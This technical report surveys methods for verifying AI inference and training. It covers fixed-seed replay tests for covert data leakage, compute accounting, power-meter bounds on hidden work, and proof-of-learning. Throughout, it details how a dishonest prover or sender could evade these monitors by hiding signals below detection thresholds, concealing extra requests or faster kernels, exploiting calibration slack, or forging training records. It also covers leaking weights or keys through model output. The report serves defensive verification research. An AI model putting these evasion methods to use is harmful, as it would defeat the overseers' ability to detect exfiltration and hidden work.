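Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turn this into a set of "margin events". They fix seven thresholds for the gap, from zero to about 2.2. A response triggers an event if it contains at least one mismatch at a position where the gap is at least as wide as the threshold. At threshold zero, any mismatch triggers the event. Events with higher thresholds are rarer in honest traffic, so a few of them are stronger evidence that a sender is deviating. With all seven, the verifier doesn't have to guess whether a sender will cause many small deviations or a few large ones.

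The verifier then estimates how often honest responses trigger each event by replaying a set of them and counting. A small set can understate the true rate by chance, so the verifier uses a cautious upper bound, q, instead of the observed share. If 50 of 125 honest responses triggered an event, the observed share would be 40% but q would be about 55%.

### Evidence as a running bet

For each event, the verifier keeps a running number, the evidence, which starts at 1. After every response it multiplies the evidence by

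E = 1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the response triggered the event and 0 if it didn't. The verifier sets λ before it sees the response. It leaves λ at zero unless earlier responses suggest a rate above q, and it caps λ so that no response can cut the evidence by more than half.

The formula describes a bet that the next response will trigger the event. If q is 20% and λ is 1.25, a response that triggers the event doubles the stake, and any other response leaves 75% of it. If 20% of responses trigger the event, the average factor is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If 40% do, the average factor is 1.25 and the stake tends to grow.

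The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler whose bets are fair or worse has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 200. The alarm therefore goes off when the evidence, averaged over the seven events, reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest server to at most 1%, made up of 0.5% from Ville's limit and 0.5% for the risk that calibration set some q too low. If the verifier instead repeated an ordinary test indefinitely, with a 1% error rate each time, it would eventually accuse every honest server.

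The guarantee covers only false alarms. How many senders the test catches is a matter for experiment.

### Senders with and without the seed

For each model, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 honest responses to set the thresholds, another 125 to calibrate the rates, and responses to 250 other prompts for testing. For each setting, they built 1,000 streams of 250 responses, drawn at random with replacement from the test responses. No honest stream set off the alarm on any model.

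A sender who didn't know the seed was caught in all 1,000 streams on every model. The median alarm came after six responses on Llama-3.2-3B, nine on Qwen3-32B, ten on OLMoE-1B-7B and 14 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Such a sender can choose between tokens with similar logits, but doesn't know which one the random numbers will favour. At a temperature of 1, the random numbers separate two tokens with equal logits by more than 0.1 95% of the time, and by more than 1.1 half the time. Most of the sender's mismatches therefore fall at wide gaps, where honest mismatches are rare.

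A sender who knows the seed can confine its mismatches to narrow gaps. The experiment tried three limits on the gap, and a looser limit let more bits through but made the sender easier to notice. The table gives the sending rate in bits per token, followed by the share of streams that set off the alarm within 250 responses:

| Model | Tightest limit | Middle limit | Loosest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
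| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069: 0% | 0.0182: 45.9% | 0.0357: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103: 5.6% | 0.0258: 100% | 0.0474: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068: 0% | 0.0165: 0% | 0.0304: 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096: 0% | 0.0238: 0% | 0.0464: 1.7% |

The test always caught the sender on Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses, but never on Qwen3-30B-A3B at the higher rate of 0.0304. The number of bits per token therefore doesn't determine whether a sender can be detected. On the two mixture-of-experts models, honest runs produce more mismatches at wide gaps, which raises the calibrated bounds and makes the sender harder to detect.

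For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an alarm that goes off at the first token Rinberg and colleagues would class as dangerous, meaning unlikely under the seed and low in the model's ranking. It went off on at least 98% of honest streams. This is unsurprising, because if one honest token in 10,000 falls into that class, 250 responses totalling 70,000 tokens contain about seven such tokens. It never went off on streams from senders without the seed, who used only tokens that the model ranked highly. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine scores over time, so the result counts against this alarm rule, not their token classes.

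Hiding the seed from the server would clearly help, but the server normally does the sampling and so needs the random numbers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest either isolating the sampler or using a protocol that reveals the randomness only after the server has committed itself. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a trusted system could keep the key that generates the random numbers and release them token by token, adding little overhead compared with running the model. The seed must also be long, since Mächtle shows that a search on one GPU can recover a 32-bit seed from a few hundred tokens of text in under a minute. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues test the sender who knows the seed because they don't assume it would stay secret if the server were fully compromised.

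### Would watching longer help?

A busy service produces 250 responses very quickly, so a sender who escapes detection for that long might still be caught later. That depends on whether the sender triggers some event more often than that event's bound q allows.

Take an invented case in which honest responses trigger an event 20% of the time, q is exactly 20%, and responses that carry a signal trigger it 40% of the time. The sender can lower its overall rate by leaving most responses alone. If the verifier always places the best bet, and this event has to set off the alarm by itself, the typical waiting times are:

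| Responses that carry a signal | Overall event rate | Responses before the alarm | Signals sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | about 70 | about 70 |
| 25% | 25% | about 980 | about 250 |
| 5% | 21% | about 23,000 | about 1,200 |

The most patient sender waits about 340 times as long as the least patient one and gets about 17 times as much hidden data past the verifier. This is close to the "square root law" of steganography, under which four times as much cover material can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection (*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, 2021). Where this law holds, watching longer does help the verifier, because each additional response lets the sender hide less than the one before.

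But the law has exceptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points out that in some models the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the traffic. The same happens here if q is above the true honest rate. If q is raised from 20% to 22% in the example, the sender who uses 5% of responses stays below it at 21%. The evidence then does not tend to grow, however long the verifier watches, so the sender can continue at the same pace for years.

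A larger calibration set would reduce this margin. With 125 calibration responses and seven events, even an event that never occurred in honest traffic gets a q of about 5.6%, so a sender could trigger it in one of every 20 responses without building up evidence. If 12,500 honest responses contained no such event, q would be about 0.06%. A verifier may therefore gain more from collecting more honest responses than from monitoring for longer.

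A verifier that knew the honest rates exactly still couldn't use them to detect a sender who matched them. To match them, the sender would have to keep the total number of mismatches at every gap width the same instead of adding to the usual ones. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that an event has no power to detect a sender who triggers it exactly as often as honest traffic does. Their events also don't measure how many mismatches a response contains or how far each exceeds the threshold. They plan to replace the events with a continuous score, which might catch senders that this version missed.

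The verifier must also decide which responses to combine. If one server in 100 is compromised, pooling all their traffic dilutes its signal a hundredfold. Keeping separate evidence for each server avoids this, but raises the expected number of false alarms to as many as one among 100 honest servers. Rinberg and colleagues note that a sender could instead spread a message over the first tokens of many users' answers, or concentrate it in one user's account, and that no single grouping suits every case.

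### When honest behaviour changes

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and serving software stay as they were during calibration. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost all tokens matched when the prover used the verifier's own set-up, but only 97% matched when it used an A100 instead of an H200. Moving honest traffic to A100s would therefore raise the mismatch rate from about 0.1% to about 3%, and a verifier that hadn't recalibrated would probably raise a false alarm.

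An alarm therefore justifies an investigation but does not prove theft. Rinberg and colleagues suggest starting with measures such as limiting the output of the suspected users or machines, then isolating machines that keep producing suspicious text and examining their code and access logs.

Recalibrating after every update works only if the verifier knows that the server is honest during calibration. If a sender is already sending covert signals, its mismatches are counted in the normal rate. A company that suspects one of its servers can calibrate on a clean one, but a treaty inspector has no reason to trust the prover and would have to produce the honest responses on its own hardware with the same set-up.

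Prompts cause a similar problem, because the bounds are averages over the prompts used in calibration. A wave of unusual but honest requests could trigger a false alarm. An accomplice could also exploit the averaging by sending prompts that rarely produce mismatches, since a bound that suits typical traffic is too loose for them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for different kinds of traffic.

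Their companion paper, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, addresses part of this problem and is due to appear in December 2026 at WIFS, an IEEE workshop on information forensics and security. Conformal methods set a threshold by ranking scores from honest examples, without assuming a particular distribution for them. As Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues describe it, the paper evens out the false-alarm rate between predictable and unpredictable text, so that a single threshold isn't too strict for one and too lax for the other. It also adds a test for individual responses, but this controls errors only for a single check, not for indefinite monitoring.

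### Secrets that need few bits

A sender can finish leaking a small secret before being caught, even if detection is fast. Responses on Qwen3-32B averaged about 450 tokens, so a sender at 0.0258 bits per token who was caught after 85 responses would already have sent about 980 bits, nearly enough for four 256-bit encryption keys. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sender at 0.0304 bits per token could send about 2,100 bits in 250 responses without triggering an alarm.

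These figures assume that the verifier replays every response. If it replays one in 100 at random, it still needs about 85 replayed responses to catch the sender on Qwen3-32B, but by then the server has sent about 8,500 responses containing about 98,000 hidden bits.

Where the test works, it protects the weights of a large model much better. Leaking a terabyte at the same rate would take roughly 700 billion responses. Even if the verifier replayed only one response in a million, the test would typically raise an alarm after about 0.01% of the weights had leaked.

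But an attacker may not need to send the weights through the text. Rinberg and colleagues describe one who has already copied an encrypted backup of a model and needs only the decryption key. At these rates, the key would fit into a few dozen answers.

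## Whether rounding slack can conceal undeclared work

A server that leaks secrets has to alter its outputs, but a data centre that trains a forbidden model on the side doesn't. To use recomputation against hidden work, a verifier needs an argument that leads from the declared outputs to everything else the chips did:

1. The declared result matches the verifier's recomputation.
2. So the prover computed the declared function.
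3. So the prover's chips did nothing else.

A tolerance makes a match weaker evidence, because a result only has to be close to count as one. But even a bit-for-bit match doesn't prove that no undeclared work was done.

### What a match establishes

The claim f(x) = y is a mathematical statement, so its truth doesn't depend on which chip computed y, when, or how many times. A prover could compute an answer once, store it, and declare the same request a thousand times. Every replay would match, and the prover could use the time declared for the other 999 runs to compute something else.

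Baker and colleagues describe three ways to inflate declared work. A prover can claim to have run the same workload, or nearly the same one, more times than it did. It can submit code containing computations that don't affect the result, and then skip them. Or it can declare an inference job whose outputs it can predict with less computation than running the model would take. They suggest looking for near-duplicates and requiring them to be rare, searching the code for useless computations, and making the prover reproduce intermediate activations as well as outputs. They expect the search for useless computations to be the hardest.

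They call a declaration "faithful" if running the declared work produces the claimed results, and "unique" if nobody could practically produce the declaration without doing the work. Recomputation alone tests whether a declaration is faithful, but not whether it is unique. Rinberg and colleagues point out that activation fingerprints have the same limitation.

Even if the prover ran all the declared work exactly as declared, it may still have had idle chips or spare hours to run undeclared jobs. Drawing more records doesn't help the verifier catch these jobs, because they have no records. The formula for the chance of catching a false record assumes that the record is among those the verifier can draw.

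### Where the hidden work runs

The simplest way to hide work is to run it in time that the declared work doesn't use. A prover could also run the hidden job as a separate program on the same chips at the same time as the declared one. The declared job would then run more slowly, but its results would stay the same (apart from any atomic additions, whose results vary anyway). A verifier who demands exact bits is therefore no more likely to find separate work than one who tolerates large errors.

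A prover could also slip undeclared requests into a declared batch. This is tempting in decode, where a few more requests add little time. The extra requests can change the order of addition, which can change the last bits of the declared results. Requests can share a batch because they use the same weights, so this method can hide extra use of the declared model, such as answering questions for a banned project, but not the training of a different one.

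The prover's remaining option is to run a faster version of the declared work and use the time saved for something else. It might store the weights in fewer bits or use a faster kernel than it declared. For example, Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one set of batch-invariant kernels. A prover who declared those kernels but ran ordinary ones would have about a fifth of its capacity left over, which it could use for any other work, including training.

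Rounding is therefore irrelevant to separate work, but it could reveal hidden requests or the use of a version that takes less compute. Whether it does depends on how closely the verifier can reproduce the prover's set-up.

### Replaying on different hardware

A verifier may not own the prover's type of GPU, or may not trust it. Cankaya tested which misreported settings remain detectable when the replay runs on a different type. The test measures the distance between results claimed under one setting and a replay under another setting on different hardware, then divides it by the average distance between results from the two types of hardware when the settings agree. The false setting stands out if this signal-to-noise ratio is far above 1, but the difference in hardware hides it if the ratio is close to 1.

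All the results below come from log-probabilities, with an A100 on one side and an H100 on the other, except for the bottom row, which used only A100s:

| What differed between the claim and the replay | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention method (three implementations) | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size (nine sizes from 1 to 17) | 1.08 | 1.03 |
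| Kernel for the same quantized weights (Marlin on or off) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Tensor parallelism (1, 2 or 4 GPUs) | 0.90 | not tested |
| Decode batch size, checked by prefill | not applicable | 0.98 |

The quantization result is strong, but AWQ and GPTQ both store weights in four bits, so a prover would gain little by swapping one for the other. The swap stands out because the two methods round the weights to different values, which would change the results even in exact arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues' earlier experiment, which detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, is better evidence that a verifier can catch a lower-precision number format.

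The three attention methods are a less obvious case, because in exact arithmetic they would all give the same answer. In a 2025 blog post, *how a bug of ai hardware may become a feature for ai*, Cankaya argued that different algorithms remain detectable because they are "qualitatively different math". For attention, it may be more accurate to say that the methods round at different points. FlashAttention-2, for instance, works through the text in blocks and rescales its running totals after each one. The difference is large enough to show up in ordinary text. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that identifies the serving program, the attention software and the hardware from the text of prompts and responses alone.

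If the verifier's GPU differs from the prover's, rounding differences between the two GPUs mask the effects of changing the batch size, tensor parallelism or kernel. The verifier can therefore check roughly which mathematics the prover used, but not how many requests shared the batch or which of two similar kernels ran. A prover that wanted to hide extra requests or save time with a faster kernel would falsify these details.

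The batch size could still have had an effect even if the ratio is near 1. When two sources of rounding error are independent, their combined distance is the square root of the sum of their squared distances. A batch effect 40% as large as the hardware effect would therefore raise the total by only about 8%, since √(1 + 0.4²) ≈ 1.08. This matches the measured figure for prefill, although chance could also explain an increase this small. A verifier who could remove the hardware difference, by using the same type of GPU or emulating it exactly, would see the batch effect by itself.

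In the bottom row, the verifier had the right GPU but checked decode results with prefill, the fast method that most published schemes rely on. The difference between the two modes hid the batch size. To check for hidden requests, the verifier would have to replay at least some answers one token at a time, giving up prefill's speed advantage.

The kernel switch is even harder to check because the software used atomic additions when Marlin was off, and the order of those additions can vary between runs. If a prover declared that kernel, even a verifier with identical hardware couldn't require the results to match bit for bit.

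### The cost of removing batch effects

With ordinary kernels, a verifier that has the right hardware and requires a bit-for-bit match also needs the declared batch size. A false batch size would usually cause a mismatch.

Batch-invariant kernels remove the need to declare the batch size. They also leave less room for covert signals, because each request has only one valid result. With ordinary kernels, the batch size can change the order of addition, so a request has several valid results. A prover who controls the schedule can pick the batch size that gives the result it wants, declare that size truthfully, and pass an exact replay.

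But the same property also removes evidence of hidden requests. If the declared answer has the same bits in a batch of four as in a batch of twelve, the verifier can't use it to detect eight undeclared requests. Cankaya acknowledges this and suggests that an agreement could require the prover to use kernels whose results do depend on the property the verifier cares about, so that a false declaration changes the bits.

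The standard kernels in Cankaya's experiments would be a poor choice for this. Because some batch sizes are equivalent in decode, a prover could sometimes declare four requests and process five. In prefill, the trace of hidden neighbours disappeared above about 4,000 tokens. According to a usage study that Cankaya cites, the average prompt on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, was about 5,400 tokens in late 2025. On software like that in the experiments, a large share of real prompts could therefore carry no such trace in prefill. Decode is more useful to the verifier for long texts, but a hidden job that only involves reading text, for example to score or sort documents, runs entirely in prefill.

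Even if engineers designed a kernel that used a different order of addition for every batch size, as they presumably could, the verifier might still miss undeclared requests. The bits depend on the order of addition, and the batch size matters only because ordinary software uses it to choose that order. Batch-invariant kernels already keep the order fixed as the batch grows. A dishonest prover could in principle do the same, keeping the order for the declared batch size while processing more requests. Cankaya claims only that replay can detect "numerically relevant" changes to the software and the batch, and this change wouldn't be one.

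Kernels sensitive to batch size can therefore expose a prover who runs the agreed software but lies about the batch, though they can't prove that the agreed software ran. For a company worried about stolen weights, batch-invariant kernels look like the better choice, because it is much less concerned about hidden requests than covert signals. A treaty inspector has to weigh both risks, and may do better to look for hidden requests by some method other than comparing numerical results.

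### Accounting for chip time

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates how much computing the prover's chips did in total and checks how much of it the declared work explains. If the declared work explains nearly all of it, too little remains for a large hidden project. The method covers every kind of hidden work, including separate jobs that leave no numerical trace.

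The most direct version counts hours. The verifier measures how long the chips were active, for instance with electricity meters, and works out how long the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

The method's weak point is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. The verifier has to assume a high value, because a prover that runs more efficiently than expected has chip time left over for undeclared work.

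Suppose a cluster of 1,000 chips runs for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the verifier assumes a utilisation of 50%. If the declared work needs 648,000 chip-hours at that rate, it accounts for 90% of the total. But if the prover's real utilisation is 60%, the declared work takes only 540,000 chip-hours, which leaves a quarter of the cluster's time free instead of a tenth. An honest prover that keeps all its chips busy with declared work at 40% utilisation would appear to be hiding something, because the verifier's calculation would account for only 80% of its time.

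A tolerance for rounding differences can indirectly make the accounts less reliable. A faster kernel raises utilisation, and a verifier who replays the work on different hardware may not be able to tell which kernel ran. Exact replay would help only if the faster kernel adds in a different order.

Simpler proposals also rely on assumed utilisation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes reports in which cloud companies would multiply peak speed, utilisation, active time and the number of chips to get each customer's total computation. Where a company can't measure utilisation, it could use a default value or infer one from power consumption. Such estimates may be good enough to spot unusually large customers, but a default value offers little protection against a state that wants to hide a project.

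Baker and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is to estimate the number of operations from physical measurements such as power draw, and to limit how many the prover may use for repeated calculations. This is easier for inference than for training, because training software often recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them. The other is to check whether each period of activity looks like the declared work, for example by comparing its pattern of power use with a reference.

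References of this kind can fail without warning. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a monitor that learns the patterns of electric current a GPU draws during declared work and flags anything else. With a complete set of references, it caught all the hidden training in the test. But suppose the operator declares prefill, decode and idling, and the inspectors record only decode for the monitor to learn from. If the alarm threshold must still accommodate all three, it rises so high that hidden training also passes. This gap in the references requires no cheating, and declared work sets off no alarms that would reveal it. The monitor also failed without warning when the examples it learned from included hidden training.

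A verifier that uses compute accounting still needs recomputation to confirm that the declared operations are real, since a prover could otherwise fill its accounts with invented jobs. The accounts in turn limit how much computing the prover can use to produce convincing false declarations.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, and a prover can't forge readings from a meter that the verifier has installed and secured. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work such a meter would miss. They express this work as a fraction, β, of the operations the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format.

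However, operations don't all use the same amount of energy. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers involved. Multiplying zeros takes little energy because few of the chip's transistors switch. The prover also chooses the number format of the hidden work, and an 8-bit operation on zeros added only about 0.51 picojoules to the total.

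A verifier who knows only the number of declared operations has to allow for the highest price. If the prover arranges to pay the lowest, it saves 1.09 picojoules per declared operation, enough for about two hidden ones. It gains a little more from the chip's background power, which varied by about 41 watts between the states tested, after an allowance for meter error. As a fraction of capacity, the hidden work that this energy can pay for is

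h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26,

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses and 0.26 comes from the background power.

The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining time. An A100's published peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit operations as for 16-bit ones, so the limit from time is 2 × (1 − h). Declaring more work raises the limit from energy but leaves less time for hidden work, so the worst case is where the two limits meet, at h = 0.42. At that point, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared format.

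The figure of 1.16 assumes that the declared work ran, and in its declared format, and that the meter is perfect. Its other assumptions favor the prover. It combines the lowest energy use for both the declared and the hidden work with the lowest background power, though perhaps no real schedule can achieve all of these at once. It also uses the A100's published speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the bound would be 0.91. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers, as they expect of serious training, it would be 0.66.

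They ran pairs of ten-second tests to find out how much of this a prover could achieve in practice. In the honest run, the GPU did a fixed number of 16-bit matrix multiplications on values that take a lot of energy to multiply, then idled. In the dishonest run, it did as many multiplications on values that take less energy and added hidden 8-bit work until the total energy use was about the same. A run passed if its energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations. The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 of capacity, with declared work taking up 0.216. So β is at least 0.41 for this GPU if the verifier has only the meter and the declared format.

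The hidden operations in that test used 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which is useless work. Kimpson and colleagues also measured 8-bit transformer blocks, the repeated units of a language model, running on real text. These used about 2.54 picojoules per operation in the less energy-intensive of two set-ups. At that rate, the energy that hid 0.41 would have been enough for only about 0.09. The demonstrated attack is therefore less alarming than it first appears, although someone might find useful work that needs less energy per operation than these blocks.

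Further restrictions lower the upper bound step by step:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, added in turn | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs it to measure its energy cost, and knows the prover's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the tested transformer blocks | 0.071 |
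| The card is warm and loaded throughout, so its background power varies less | 0.059 |

Recomputation lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.34 because a verifier who re-runs the declared work uses the actual numbers, so the prover can no longer claim that low-energy data took a lot of energy to process. This reduction doesn't come from matching bits. The 0.34 bound assumes that the energy per operation measured on the verifier's hardware is within 0.05 picojoules of the true value. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2–3% between A100s but didn't test other chips. If the gap were 0.2 picojoules, as they suppose for chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54.

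The clock speed is a bigger obstacle. A chip usually needs a higher voltage to run faster, which raises the energy each operation uses by a factor of up to about 1.5. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work barely lowers the bound, which stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues write that no method for establishing the clock speed is ready for use, although an antenna beside the rack might one day work. So a verifier can't yet achieve the bounds of 0.34, 0.071 and 0.059.

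Even a fraction of 0.059 would equal the capacity of about 12,000 GPUs if it applied to a cluster of 200,000, and Baker and colleagues want to detect projects that use thousands of chips for months. Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a bound for whole facilities, because the prover could distribute declared and hidden work among the chips in many ways. They also read the energy from the GPU's own counter. An external meter would include losses from cooling and power conversion, which would loosen the bound.

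The bound uses only the total energy from the meter readings. Kimpson and colleagues expect that including how power rises and falls over time would tighten it further. A time limit would also help. In their tests, the dishonest run no longer fitted into the ten seconds once the declared work took up more than about 24% of capacity.

### Watching what leaves the building

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* focuses on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, because hidden work is of little use if nobody can get its results. The proposed device hashes the traffic and overwrites details, such as the timing of data packets, that could otherwise carry messages. This limits what a prover can send out but, as the paper states, doesn't directly prevent hidden workloads, since a model can train for months without sending anything out of the data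 centre.

The device also does little to restrict incoming messages. User prompts, images and documents vary so much that a prover could hide data or instructions for a secret job among them. The prover can therefore supply a hidden workload from outside, even if sending out the results is difficult.

Taps inside the data centre would monitor the work more directly. Baker and colleagues sketch a system that records random samples of what goes into and out of each chip or server, including the kernels, so that a verifier could check whether this traffic fits the declared program. But no one yet knows how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only that program. Storing all the traffic from one tap could also fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Taps that can also send data might fill most of a cluster's memory with known contents and read them back, which would leave little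 room for a hidden model at that moment.

Another option is to slow down the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the constant exchange of updates that large-scale training normally needs. This would make it much harder to secretly train a big model across the whole data centre, but a group could still run undeclared requests or smaller projects.

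A limit on exports works better against large results than small ones. Sending out a terabyte of a hidden model's weights would take more than two days even in the worst-case estimate given earlier. Much less data has to leave if the model stays inside and sends out only its conclusions. An uncompressed 500-token answer takes about 8,600 bits. At 0.1 hidden bits per token, it would fit into 86,000 tokens of ordinary output, which one GPU in the same estimate produces in 43 seconds. Even if exact replay closed this channel completely, faked hardware failures could still carry the answer out in about a week.

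## Why training is harder to check than inference

A verifier may also want to replay declared training, for instance to confirm that a run used only the declared data. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples (the forward pass). The software then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error (the backward pass). The result is the gradient, which has one number for every weight. The simplest rule for updating the weights is

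θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η g_t,

where θ_t stands for the weights at step t, g_t for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

### Errors that carry over

With prefill, the verifier keeps mismatches separate by always continuing from the served text. To do the same in training, it would continue from the prover's weights, but storing them after every step takes a huge amount of space. Without them, the verifier has to continue from its own weights, which already differ slightly from the prover's.

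A simplified case with a single weight shows when such a difference grows. Let d_t be the difference between two runs, h the curvature of the error around the current weight, and r_t the new rounding difference. Then approximately

d_(t+1) = (1 − ηh) d_t + r_t.

A small enough step pulls the two runs together in a valley, where h is positive, but the runs move apart on a ridge, where h is negative. If ηh stayed at −0.01, a difference would grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. Real models have valleys and ridges in different directions at once, so the formula can't predict how far two runs will diverge.

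*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) measured the divergence on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but weights from different types moved further apart as training went on, even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. The finished image classifiers had similar accuracies (89.9–90.7%) but could give very different predictions for the same picture. The distance between finished models averaged 1.1, compared with 133 when the order of the training data differed.

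### Sums that inference doesn't need

The backward pass introduces more long sums, and some of its kernels use atomic additions, whose order can vary between runs. Cankaya found atomic additions in parts of FlashAttention-3's backward pass and notes that some normalisation kernels use them too. Cankaya's bit-exact results cover only inference.

Large training runs also divide each batch among many chips, then add up the chips' gradients in an operation called all-reduce. The order of addition affects rounding here too. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that all-reduce can be repeatable when each chip handles a share of the batch. Tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices among chips, is harder to make repeatable. The fast method the paper recommends stops being repeatable for transfers above 128 megabytes,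 and the settings that force a fixed order cut the bandwidth between chips by 64–89%.

Many training runs use dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero, and a recorded seed may not be enough to reproduce those random choices. Srivastava and colleagues found that, given the same seed, PyTorch, a common AI library, produced the same random numbers on five GPU types for lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 one type produced a different list. They solved this by generating long lists in shorter pieces.

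### What the finished weights can hold

Most of the numbers a model computes are discarded once it has produced an answer, but the weights remain, and the developer may publish or sell them. Anyone who receives the weights also receives any message hidden in their low-order bits. A tolerance of 1 ULP leaves room for about 1.6 bits per weight, so a model with eight billion weights could hold about 1.6 gigabytes of hidden data.

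A verifier that compared only the finished weights would have to accept differences much larger than 1 ULP. A distance of 1.1, spread evenly over the 117 million weights of the larger model that Srivastava and colleagues tested, is about 0.0001 per weight. For an FP32 weight of 0.02 (an assumed size), this is more than 50,000 ULP, so roughly the lowest 16 of its 24 binary digits could be changed without the verifier rejecting the weights. Converting the weights to BF16 before publication would remove most of this freedom, but not all of it, because the accepted range would often include two neighbouring BF16 values.

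### Proof-of-learning

Checking training in short segments prevents differences from building up over a whole run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning*, partly so that developers could show that they had trained a model themselves and not stolen it. As Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, the scheme works as follows:

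1. The prover saves the weights every k steps, and records which data it used and the training settings.
2. The verifier loads one set of saved weights, W_t, and repeats the next k steps with the recorded data.
3. It accepts the segment if its result is closer than a threshold δ to the prover's next saved weights, W_(t+k).
4. To save work, it checks only the segments with the largest changes, because the designers expected false records to contain unusually large jumps.

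The verifier sets the tolerance δ above the differences that hardware causes, but well below the distance between two separate training runs. Jia and colleagues tried several ways of faking a record and found that none took less computation than honest training, but they did not prove that the scheme is secure.

### Why the accepted distance was exploitable

A fixed distance threshold is a weak check on a training step shorter than the threshold. Suppose the threshold δ is 0.05, the prover's weights move by 0.01 in one direction, and the verifier's move by 0.01 in the opposite direction. The results are only 0.02 apart, so the verifier accepts a step that went the wrong way. A prover can exploit this by making its false steps small enough. An earlier attack of this kind needed a loose threshold and segments of 100 steps, and Fang and colleagues point out that a verifier could stop it by choosing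 shorter segments. They then developed attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings.

They also showed that a prover could influence which segments the verifier checked. If the verifier checks only the segments with the largest changes, the prover can compute those honestly and falsify the others. The verifier can avoid this by choosing segments at random after the prover has committed to its records.

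Fang and colleagues suggest a tighter threshold that scales with the length of the step. It requires the difference between two updates to be smaller than either update, so the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. This threshold stopped all the attacks known at the time, but the researchers could not prove that it would stop others. They showed that a tightest possible threshold exists for any chosen rate of accepting honest steps, but nobody knew how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training.

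Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) also found, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights, up to a small error at each step. This is possible because a gradient is an average over a batch, and the averages of two large random batches from similar data are nearly equal. A prover can therefore claim to have trained on data it never used and blame the remaining difference on rounding.

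Later measurements make data forging look less practical. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors left by existing forgeries with honest reproduction errors for several kinds of neural network. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with a tight threshold would catch them. Suliman and colleagues also suspect, but haven't proved, that finding a different batch with exactly the same gradient is computationally infeasible. But a covert sender can train on the declared data and alter the results by less than the honest error, so it doesn't need to find other data that fits.

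### Limiting the total deviation

Tiny deviations can add up in training, because a prover could push the weights in the same direction at every step. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a system that limits the total deviation. It checks differentially private training, which caps the length of each example's gradient and adds noise to protect the people in the data. An untrusted GPU calculates the gradients, while a protected area of the CPU adds the noise, updates the weights and recomputes a random tenth of the steps.

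When a recomputed gradient differs slightly, the system accepts the difference but adds it to a running total, and it stops the run if the total exceeds a limit. When the difference is larger, the system recomputes the gradient in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). If the gradient now agrees closely enough, the system accepts it, but it allows only a limited number of such cases.

Ge and colleagues measure deviations in units of C, and in their tests one unit had about as much influence as one completely forged step. A prover had at most a 5% chance of exceeding a total of 5.48 units for RoBERTa (a text classifier), 9.50 for GPT-2 or 2.51 for an image classifier without being stopped. Because the runs had thousands of steps, these totals are a fairly strict limit on steering a model. The system added 4.4–14.9% to the training time for the language models.

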